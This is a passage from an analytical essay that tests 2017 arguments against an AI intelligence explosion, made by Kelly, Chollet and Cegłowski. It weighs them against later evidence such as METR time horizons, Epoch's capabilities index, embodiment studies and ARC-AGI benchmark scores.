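A more serious complaint is that METR's tasks are unlike most work, because they are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check the results. METR (2026), a note by a main author of the time-horizon paper, reports that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. For visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which looked at fields beyond software, including self-driving, found similar exponential trends starting from different levels.

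The November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results count against reading a one-week horizon as the ability to do any week of skilled work. They don't show whether ability at such tasks is growing exponentially, which would take several measurements over time to establish.

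In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam presents the best evidence against the chart, drawn from real work inside two AI companies. He estimates that models complete 80% of tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and, after adjusting for vague or impossible requests, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from benchmarks were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

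Some of the gap in length arises because METR times people who have never seen the problem, while an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. The slow growth is harder to explain. Researchers may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference. Five months at one company is too short a record to tell a slow exponential from a straight line. Naam's figures therefore undermine forecasts that treat the METR trend as a trend in real research, but they don't restore Kelly's claim that no measure shows exponential growth.

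### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model on its Capabilities Index. Because different models have taken some of the same tests, Epoch can compare a newer model's results on hard tests with an older model's results on easy ones. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

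The best score on this index has risen along a fairly straight line that got steeper once, around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Another Epoch AI analysis, with a different starting date, found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

This growth is linear because the score rises by the same number of points each year, however high it already is. At 15 points a year, the frontier goes from 130 to 145 to 160. An exponential with the same first step would go from 130 to 145 to about 162, and the gap would keep widening. The points also have no natural zero. Epoch could add 1,000 to every score without changing what the index measures, so ratios between scores have no meaning. A model with 150 points isn't "15% smarter" than one with 130, just as 20°C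 isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

It looks as though METR and Epoch disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they don't. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index go with one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. On that rule, a horizon $H$ and an index score $E$ are related by

$$H \propto 2^{E/5}.$$

A steady gain of 15 points a year then means that task length doubles three times a year, so each year's models complete tasks eight times as long as the previous year's. Toby Walsh raised this problem of scale in 2016, and real data now illustrate it.

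Nobody has a good argument that either scale is the true one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, says that answering Kelly's kind of question requires an interval scale, on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, and that AI has none. METR's scale is also known to be distorted. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

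### What exponential inputs buy

Kelly was right that the inputs grow exponentially. From 2010 to 2024, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew roughly four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 estimate that the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, the rate at which they can move data, had grown 4.1-fold a year. Spending has also risen, but more slowly than computing power, because each dollar now buys more computation.

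The link from computing power to performance starts with loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Developers have found that loss tends to fall as a power of the computing power used in training, known as compute. In its simplest form, this scaling law is

$$L = kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is loss, $C$ is compute, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by a factor $x$ for which $x^{-0.05} = 1/2$. That gives $x = 2^{20}$, or about a million. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, this takes about ten years, and the loss falls by only 7% in any one year.

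A small fall in loss can be a large gain on another measure, even though this looks like the huge effort for a small return that Kelly described. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. The probability it gave to a passage of 100 words is therefore $e^{-100L}$. If a year's progress cuts the loss by 7%, from 2.00 to 1.86, that probability rises from $e^{-200}$ to $e^{-186}$, about 1.2 million times higher.

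The same compounding occurs in long tasks, which have more practical use than reproducing one particular passage. Suppose a task fails as soon as one step goes wrong. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps.

Recent models have departed from the simple scaling law in a way Kelly didn't foresee. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from a few minutes to about six hours. Nearly all of that progress came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models. Pretraining has begun to improve again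 since GPT-5.3.

This later training also takes compute, and its share of the total has been growing. A developer can raise spending on one stage quickly only while that stage is a small part of the budget, so *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, predicted that the horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If the 3.6-month doubling time is right, the slowdown hasn't come yet.

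### Which part of Kelly's claim survives

Kelly's claim no longer holds as worded. He wrote "no matter how you measure it", so one reasonable measure that doubles at regular intervals is enough to refute it, and METR's time horizon is such a measure. Kelly had argued that intelligence is many separate abilities with no overall score, so under his theory only single abilities can be measured. That weakens the objection that finishing software tasks isn't intelligence. In 2017 no one could have shown that he was wrong, because METR's series starts two years later. Kelly also said himself that things might change.

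The strongest reading of Kelly's claim, which he took from Kurzweil, is that exponentially growing effort raises output one level at a time. This partly holds, since Epoch's index has risen in this way and nobody has kept AI improving at this rate without rapidly increasing the inputs. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI concluded that current trends in compute, power and data could probably continue until 2030. But no company can quadruple its computing power every year indefinitely. On Kelly's view, progress will slow sharply if the inputs stop growing.

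Kelly's assumption that gaining one level at a time means little has not held up. One level on Epoch's scale can separate a model that finishes a morning's work from one that finishes a day's. There is also some evidence that output can speed up without faster growth in training compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an investigation in which METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speedup.

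### A ceiling just above our heads

Kelly's fourth heresy was that intelligence can't grow without limit. Temperature, space and speed are all finite, he argued, so reason is probably finite too. He asked what evidence there was that the limit wasn't at or just above human intelligence.

Intelligence plausibly has some limit, but that limit could be far above human level. Speed has a limit too, and light travels about 30 million times faster than a sprinter. The people Kelly was criticising also don't need intelligence to be unlimited for their argument to work. A machine that improved until it was far beyond every human and then stopped for good would still be a superintelligence.

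Kelly's suggestion that humans are the limit was already wrong when he made it, at least for single abilities. He wrote in the same essay that a calculator is a genius at mathematics and that Google's memory is already beyond ours. A better version would say that a mind as broad as ours can't get much better than ours. That can't be tested yet, because no machine is as broad as a person, and progress towards that point can't show whether machines could go beyond it.

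METR's chart doesn't support either side here. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and METR has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where the horizon might level off. Tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of that ceiling. The chart also measures tasks in human working time, so a task that no person could ever finish can't be placed on it.

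## Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on its situation

In his 2017 essay, François Chollet also made an argument that doesn't rely on the no-free-lunch theorem. He saw the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, surroundings, other people and a culture. He wrote that people who expect an intelligence explosion imagine a "brain in jar" that engineers could make as intelligent as they liked while everything around it stayed the same. He compared this to trying to increase a factory's output by speeding up its conveyor belt.

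Chollet supports this claim with examples about people. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop ordinary human intelligence and can't pick up language when they return. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have faced few mental challenges. A human brain in an octopus's body might not last a few days, because it is wired to control hands and to suck with a mouth. Most people with extraordinary IQs don't solve the world's great problems. He therefore called our environment the present bottleneck on intelligence.

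Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, agreed that no mind works independently of its surroundings and said that neither he nor Bostrom had claimed otherwise. He argued that a mind needs some experience to master a new problem, but not necessarily thirty years of it rather than three days. He also thought wild children were weak evidence. Human children have always had other humans around, so there was no evolutionary pressure for a brain that could develop without them, but an engineer might have reason to build one. He thought people with high IQs were weak evidence too, because all human brains have nearly the same design, and comparing them reveals little about a very different one. The failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets, for example, doesn't show that humans can't build them.

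In a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why one person changes history. But he thought that simulating a large population of even average people, running faster than real ones, would speed up scientific discovery.

Yudkowsky's best example was AlphaGo Zero, because human skill at Go fits Chollet's theory so well. Players learn from a huge archive of past games and from living masters, and even the most talented person working the game out alone would lose to a low-ranked professional. AlphaGo Zero overtook the masters in three days with no archive or teachers. Yudkowsky asked why a more general program couldn't overtake human reasoning in the same way.

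AlphaGo Zero could practise without contact with the outside world partly because Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner. Most human problems have no such clear test of success. Developers of the general systems of the 2020s instead took a route that Yudkowsky also mentioned, when he asked whether an AI couldn't "eat the Internet". LLMs never had a body or a family, yet one model can draft a contract, explain a chemical reaction and fix a program. This counts heavily against Chollet's stronger statement, which links intelligence to a specific body, environment, upbringing and problem. But these models learned from human culture in written form, and nobody has built a comparably general system without it.

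### Situated or embodied

Chollet's argument combines situatedness and embodiment, which Rodney Brooks has kept apart since 1991. Brooks repeats his original definitions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). A machine is situated if the here and now of the world directly influences its behaviour, with no abstract description in between. It is embodied if it has a body and its actions feed straight back into what it senses. Brooks gives an example of each combination of the two properties.

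| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Not situated** | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot that someone throws into the air, which senses only its own motion and moves its limbs to stop spinning |
| **Situated** | A robot face that talks with a person and responds to their words and movements | A warehouse cart that avoids people and goes wherever someone lightly pushes it |

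Brooks doesn't count the talking face as really embodied because, although it is a physical object, it doesn't physically interact with its surroundings. He thinks developers of humanoid robots now make a similar mistake. Their training methods ignore a robot's forces and inertia, or try to cancel them out, which in his view turns the robots into "apps with legs and arms". This is a serious problem for machines that do physical work, such as helping a frail person out of bed, but not for machines that write contracts.

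By these definitions, an LLM that answers a question purely from its training is neither situated nor embodied. An agent that opens a live web page, clicks something and reacts to the result is situated, at least in a digital world, but has no body. Language models therefore let researchers study how much of human understanding can develop without either property during training.

### Which concepts text alone can teach

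People learn what "flower" means by hearing the word and by seeing and smelling flowers, and it is hard to separate what each source contributes. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on a study of this problem, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see language models as a tool for separating them.

That study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compared language models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as how pleasant they are or how easily they call up an image. In the Lancaster norms, people had rated how much they experience each concept through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

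The preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), describes the design in detail. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much the same instructions as the human raters, ran each model four times and averaged its answers. They then compared the models' ranking of the words with the human ranking on each of 18 qualities. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing to do with each other. These are some of the preprint's results:

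| Quality | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Use of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models did worse on the senses and on movement, as Chollet would have expected. But the published title makes the result sound more absolute than it is, since 0.57 is well above zero. When the researchers compared single runs of GPT-4 with individual people, it agreed with a person about as well as two people agree with each other on touch, sight, taste, inner bodily sensation and use of the hand and arm. It agreed less well on hearing, smell and the other body parts.

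GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities most closely related to sight. Across the 18 qualities, the correlation between GPT-4's improvement and how closely the quality relates to sight was 0.77. This suggests that even one added sense helps, although GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI didn't disclose, so the images may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the remaining gap might be closed without adding another sense. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which extra training on a portion of the human ratings substantively improved models' sensorimotor judgments.

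Newer models still describe abstract concepts differently from people when they aren't given a rating scale. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments on 21 models, asking them to produce properties of abstract concepts. People tend to mention feelings, bodily experiences and social situations. No model's answers correlated with the human ones above 0.37, while the ceiling for people was above 0.9. The models came much closer when asked for ratings directly, and larger models did better. The researchers also found internal features related to bodily and social experience in Google's open Gemma models. The models therefore seem to have more of this information than they use when listing properties.

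All of these experiments measure how closely a model resembles people, not how well it solves problems. People born blind can talk about colour much as sighted people do. A model that misjudges how much "kick" involves the leg may still correctly calculate where the ball will land. The gaps between models and people are evidence that human bodies shape human concepts, but they don't show that a mind needs a body to be intelligent.

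Models may also get some of the benefit of a body indirectly. *Language writ large* suggests that constraints inherent in human language at a large scale may explain some of the coherence of ChatGPT's answers. If the way people use words reflects the world they see and touch, a model trained on enough of those words could learn a good deal about that world, though it would still depend on people with bodies to write them.

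### Kelly's claim about wet tissue

Kevin Kelly went further than Chollet and argued that the material of a brain matters too. His third heresy is that cost will limit any attempt to emulate human thinking in another medium. His essay, also published on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that all general-purpose computers are equivalent, so silicon could run any process a brain can. Kelly objects that this equivalence assumes unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, so two very different ones won't do the same thinking equally fast. He concludes that a very human-like thought process has to run on "very human-like wet tissue". He expects growing such tissue to be hugely expensive, and notes that people can already make a human in nine months.

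Kelly is right that the Church–Turing thesis doesn't account for speed, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a process needs $k$ times as many steps on new hardware, which performs each step $s$ times as fast. The process then takes $k/s$ times as long as it did on the original hardware. A modern laptop can run old console games at full speed, on a chip quite unlike the console's, because $s$ is larger than $k$. For a human brain, $k$ could be enormous, since neurons may save energy by exploiting the chemistry of their own tissue. Nobody knows how large it is, and it can't be determined from the Church–Turing thesis.

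Brains are cheap to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* estimates the energy cost of people playing unfamiliar puzzle games. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At nine games a session, that is less than a tenth of a cent per game. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would be almost $19 a game even if the test had contained 1,000 games. The comparison favors the brain because it leaves out the player's food, upbringing and wages. ARC Prize paid players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

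Kelly's claim that only wet tissue will produce very human-like thought cannot yet be tested, because nobody has said how to measure how human-like a thought process is. His milder prediction, that large AIs on silicon would have "unhuman-like minds", has held so far and fits the odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses in today's models. The prediction is no objection to superintelligence, though, because a superintelligent machine must outperform people but need not think like them. Kelly regarded thinking differently as AI's chief asset.

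### How long a machine's childhood takes

Maciej Cegłowski's talk on Idle Words makes an "argument from childhood", which holds that even the smartest person begins life helpless and needs years of contact with the world and other people. An AI might develop faster, but observations of the real world take seconds or longer, and the first AI would have only humans to interact with. Its development would therefore "necessarily take place on human timescales". Cegłowski added that more intelligent animals have longer childhoods, so people might have to babysit an AI for decades before it became dangerous.

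MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered that a machine can collect many people's experience at once. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years handles 100,000 patient visits. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) deals with roughly that many people every 3.6 hours, or about 2,400 times a year, so a system that learned from one year of NHS data would have nearly 50,000 years' worth of one doctor's cases.

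MIRI's other example was AlphaGo. MIRI guessed that the two-year-old program had played about as many training games as its 33-year-old opponent, Lee Sedol. This guess greatly understates how much practice such programs need. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. These systems develop quickly because they can play an enormous number of games in a short time, even though they learn less from each game than a person would.

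Language models follow the same pattern. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text amounts to 20,000 years of human reading, and developers train such models in months. Cegłowski also overlooked copying. Every child has to learn to read from scratch, but a company can train a model once and then run thousands of copies.

After this long training, a model can sometimes learn a new task from very little experience. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. But the games change only when the player acts, and a given action always has the same effect, unlike in dealings with a baby or a business partner.

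Cegłowski's claim about human timescales is therefore out of date. Its strongest version, that some learning requires interaction with a world that can't be hurried, still partly holds. An AI can study a million patients at once, but if a treatment is untried, it will have to wait five years to learn how patients are doing five years after receiving it.

### Stranded experts

Cegłowski named his other argument after *Gilligan's Island*, an American sitcom about castaways whose brilliant professor can build a radio out of coconuts but can't build a boat. He thought Intel's best chip designers, stuck on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again. Making chips takes a whole civilisation, and he accused people who fear AI of treating intelligence as a property of individual minds.

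MIRI thought this was backwards. A data centre could contain a separate Einstein on every server rather than one giant Einstein, and whatever one learned, the rest could have almost at once. More hardware would mean more Einsteins, with no need to recruit or train anyone. They could also start with all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky, in his reply to Chollet, added that groups of people combine their intelligence badly. Garry Kasparov won a single game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

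The castaways lack factories and the knowledge in other people's heads. Language models can now supply much of that knowledge, since a single model has been trained on text about every stage of chip-making, from refining silicon to testing the finished product. Much of what experienced engineers know was never written down, but the model would still be very useful to the castaways.

The model would not supply the factories, which MIRI's reply doesn't mention. It would be even worse off on the island than the engineers, who could fish for food, because it would stop as soon as the power failed. Cegłowski's thought experiment can't yet be tested as he worded it, because nobody will carry it out. His broader point, that civilisation's abilities don't fit inside one mind, partly holds. But it does little to show that AI is safe, because developers connect their models to the same internet, suppliers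 and machines that everyone else uses, and none plans to put its AI on an island.

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 allow a rare comparison of the same model in different situations. The test, from ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, consists of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover for themselves. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published Astra's scores with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games.

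With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI had complained in July about how this affected its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A chess player in this position would forget the plan after each move unless it was written in a notebook.

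The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning from one action to the next, and when the history grows too long, it condenses the old material instead of deleting it. These are the scores for every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
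| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every level. Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning when its memory was intact. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the better harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better harness was also cheaper at every level. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the better one used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and took less than a third of the time.

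This is good evidence for a modest version of Chollet's view, but it doesn't support his claim that surroundings are the bottleneck and brains are not. Sol had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. Replacing it with Astra on the same harness added 54.9 points, and then improving the harness added 37.2. When OpenAI gave Sol a better memory, its score on the public games, a different set, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, but it still didn't catch up with Astra. The model and its situation each limited how much improving the other could raise the score.

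Whether the harness counts as surroundings is also debatable. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness takes away something the model would normally have, much as a drug might take away a person's memory. On that view, the Adapter repaired the brain rather than changing the environment. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness a fair test and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Chollet's theory gives no rule for deciding where the mind ends. If memory, training text and tools all belong to the situation, there may be very little left to call the brain, and his claim becomes almost impossible to refute.

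ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for navigation, then others for fighting, predicting the guards' patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human players had no such help. But the results point to a weakness in Chollet's argument that intelligence can grow only if mind and environment develop together, because Astra was improving its own working environment during a game.

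Events have overtaken Chollet's claim that intelligence is tied to a particular body, upbringing and problem. The strongest reading of the claim still holds, which is that what a mind can do depends on the knowledge, memory and tools available to it. Yudkowsky had already granted this in 2017. This dependence offers little reassurance about AI, because OpenAI tripled its model's score by switching on two settings, whereas people took generations to build good surroundings for themselves.

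## Tests the critics set in advance: Chollet's puzzles and Etzioni's warning signs

Two of the critics later said what a machine would have to do to impress them. François Chollet published a set of puzzles in 2019, and Oren Etzioni published a list of warning signs in February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. Machines have now done much of what the two asked for, and the critics can't easily dismiss that evidence because they named it in advance.

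### Intelligence as efficiency

By 2019, programs had beaten champions at chess, Go and several video games. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that none of this measured intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill at any single task with built-in knowledge or training data. With enough of either, a system that learns very badly can still perform very well. We can infer that a person who plays good chess is intelligent, because people have to use a general ability to learn the game. A chess program doesn't learn the game that way, so Chollet attributed the intelligence to the people who built it.

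Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. The core of his formula is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already seen. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it learned from practice. Chollet weights the ratio by the skill the system reaches and averages it over many tasks. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task of difficulty 10, one using 5 units of priors and experience and the other using 500. Dividing difficulty by those units gives ratios of 2 and 0.02, so the first system is 100 times as efficient, although both would score the same on a test of their final skill.

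Nobody can calculate this for a real system. The units come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general procedure can find that program. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, also questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet needed a practical substitute, so he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

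### One puzzle, step by step

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as what an object is and what it means for one thing to be inside another.

In one of the public puzzles, the first pair looks like this, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

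```
Input            Output
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

Only two cells have changed, both from black to yellow. Each had green above, below, left and right, so a reasonable first guess is that a black cell with four green neighbours turns yellow. Later pairs contain larger green loops. Everything inside those loops turns yellow, including cells without green on all four sides, so the first guess was too narrow. The inside of a loop with a gap stays black. In every pair, yellow fills any area that green completely encloses. The solver then has to apply this rule to a bigger grid and get every cell right.

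People take about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and each gives only a handful of examples, far too few for ordinary statistical learning.

### Three versions and their scores

| Version | Released | Human result | Early AI score | Later AI score |
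|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 80% | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% for the average test-taker, 100% for a panel | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | People solved every game | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for five years. The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models didn't do much better for a long time. In June 2024 the physicist Sean Carroll, introducing Chollet on the Mindscape podcast, put their typical scores at 20 or 30%, against about 80% for people. Later that year, contestants reached 53.5% with a technique that briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's examples.

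In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on Chollet's ARC puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training, which the rules allowed. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, both the extra computation and the training on similar puzzles make the result less impressive, but no earlier language model had come close to these scores.

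ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes for each. To make sure that every puzzle was solvable, the designers tested them on more than 400 untrained people and kept those that at least two people solved within two attempts. This standard didn't require that most people could solve a puzzle, and ARC Prize puts the average test-taker's score at 60%. The best AI score rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months.

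ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with the puzzle games that Astra played under different harnesses. The player sees a 64-by-64 board and a few controls, and has to discover even what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The scoring changed too. A model that finishes a level gets

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2,$$

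up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 20 actions, a model that took 25 would score 64%, and one that took 40 would score 25%. An ordinary player would therefore also score below 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the designers planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as the human. A level finished at that limit would earn 4%, so an average below 1% means that the first models failed to finish nearly all the levels.

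The best score at launch was 0.37%, which ARC Prize changed to 0.50% when it revised its paper in April. On 3 September, ARC Prize announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The record may have changed since then, because the late-November rankings in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What Chollet has conceded

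Chollet had doubts about neural networks before he wrote his essay on the intelligence explosion. In July 2017 he wrote that deep learning could only perform "local generalization", adapting to situations very close to its past data, while people adapt to radically new ones. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called language an operating system for the mind, a layer on top of cognition and not its foundation. On that view, a system trained mainly on language would lack most of what makes people think well.

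He was harsher in June 2024, when he told the Mindscape podcast that LLMs are big curves fitted to data. He said they can fill in between the points they have seen but "cannot invent anything", and seem creative only because nobody has read everything they were trained on. Correcting one mistake doesn't correct the underlying fault, he said, so companies pay thousands of people to patch answers one at a time. He granted that LLMs have some intelligence, though very little. The same month, he told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly by drawing so much attention to LLMs.

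Then o3 beat Chollet's puzzles. In December 2024 he called the result a surprising and important jump, said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, and told readers to revise their intuitions about AI. He also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He wrote that AGI would have arrived when nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In 2025 he said that he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, which puts it around 2030.

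The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, goes further. It says reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It expects AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, and it cites an automated system that found a new result in quantum physics in late 2025. But it says these models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and a program can check their answers, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. It also says that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation are "well outside our reach".

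Chollet has conceded nothing on the intelligence explosion. The list of essays on his website, which he has updated since co-founding the AI company Ndea in 2025, still includes *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, from 2012, and the 2017 essay, with a summary that attributes the idea of an explosion to "a profound misunderstanding". The list also confirms that his own title for the 2017 essay uses "implausibility", not "impossibility".

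The claim that LLMs cannot invent anything is out of date. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and the paper on Chollet's own benchmark accepts that an AI system has produced new physics. The claim does hold in its strongest reading, which is that learning to predict text is not enough by itself to make a model good at unfamiliar problems, however much text it sees. Base models, which have had no training in reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after it came out.

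Chollet was less right about what would fill the gap. In July 2017 he predicted that systems would combine neural networks for intuition with formal, program-like modules for reasoning. Reasoning models do need something besides intuition, as he expected, but they mostly get it by writing out their working in ordinary text, using the same kind of network he had described as a curve.

### Has the goal moved?

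Critics of ARC object that each time a machine passes a test that was supposed to require intelligence, skeptics produce a harder one. Chollet answered this in 2019, before any system had beaten a version of ARC. He argued that if intelligence is the process of acquiring skills, then no skill can prove it, so moving on from chess to something else corrected a mistake and didn't change the goal. He allowed one exception, for a test of learning new skills across a broad range of tasks.

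But ARC was supposed to be that exception. If it worked as intended, passing it should be strong evidence of intelligence, and a skeptic shouldn't be able to dismiss it the way he dismissed chess.

The designers reply that developers have found a way to train models for ARC too. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. Hardly any private puzzle will then be truly new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* offers one piece of evidence: Google's Gemini 3, working on grids of plain numbers, called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta". These match ARC's colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

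This shows that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC material, but not how much that raised its score. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes a better check, testing whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use the rule in closely related ways. Someone who understood the rule for the green loops should also be able to draw a new example or say which of two grids breaks the rule.

ARC-AGI-3 itself provides a clearer case of skill that people supplied to a model. The Decoder describes testing with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-built a harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence behind the first score plainly came from the people who built the harness. The same objection doesn't apply to Astra's 62.7%, because the games were private and every model gets the same general-purpose harness.

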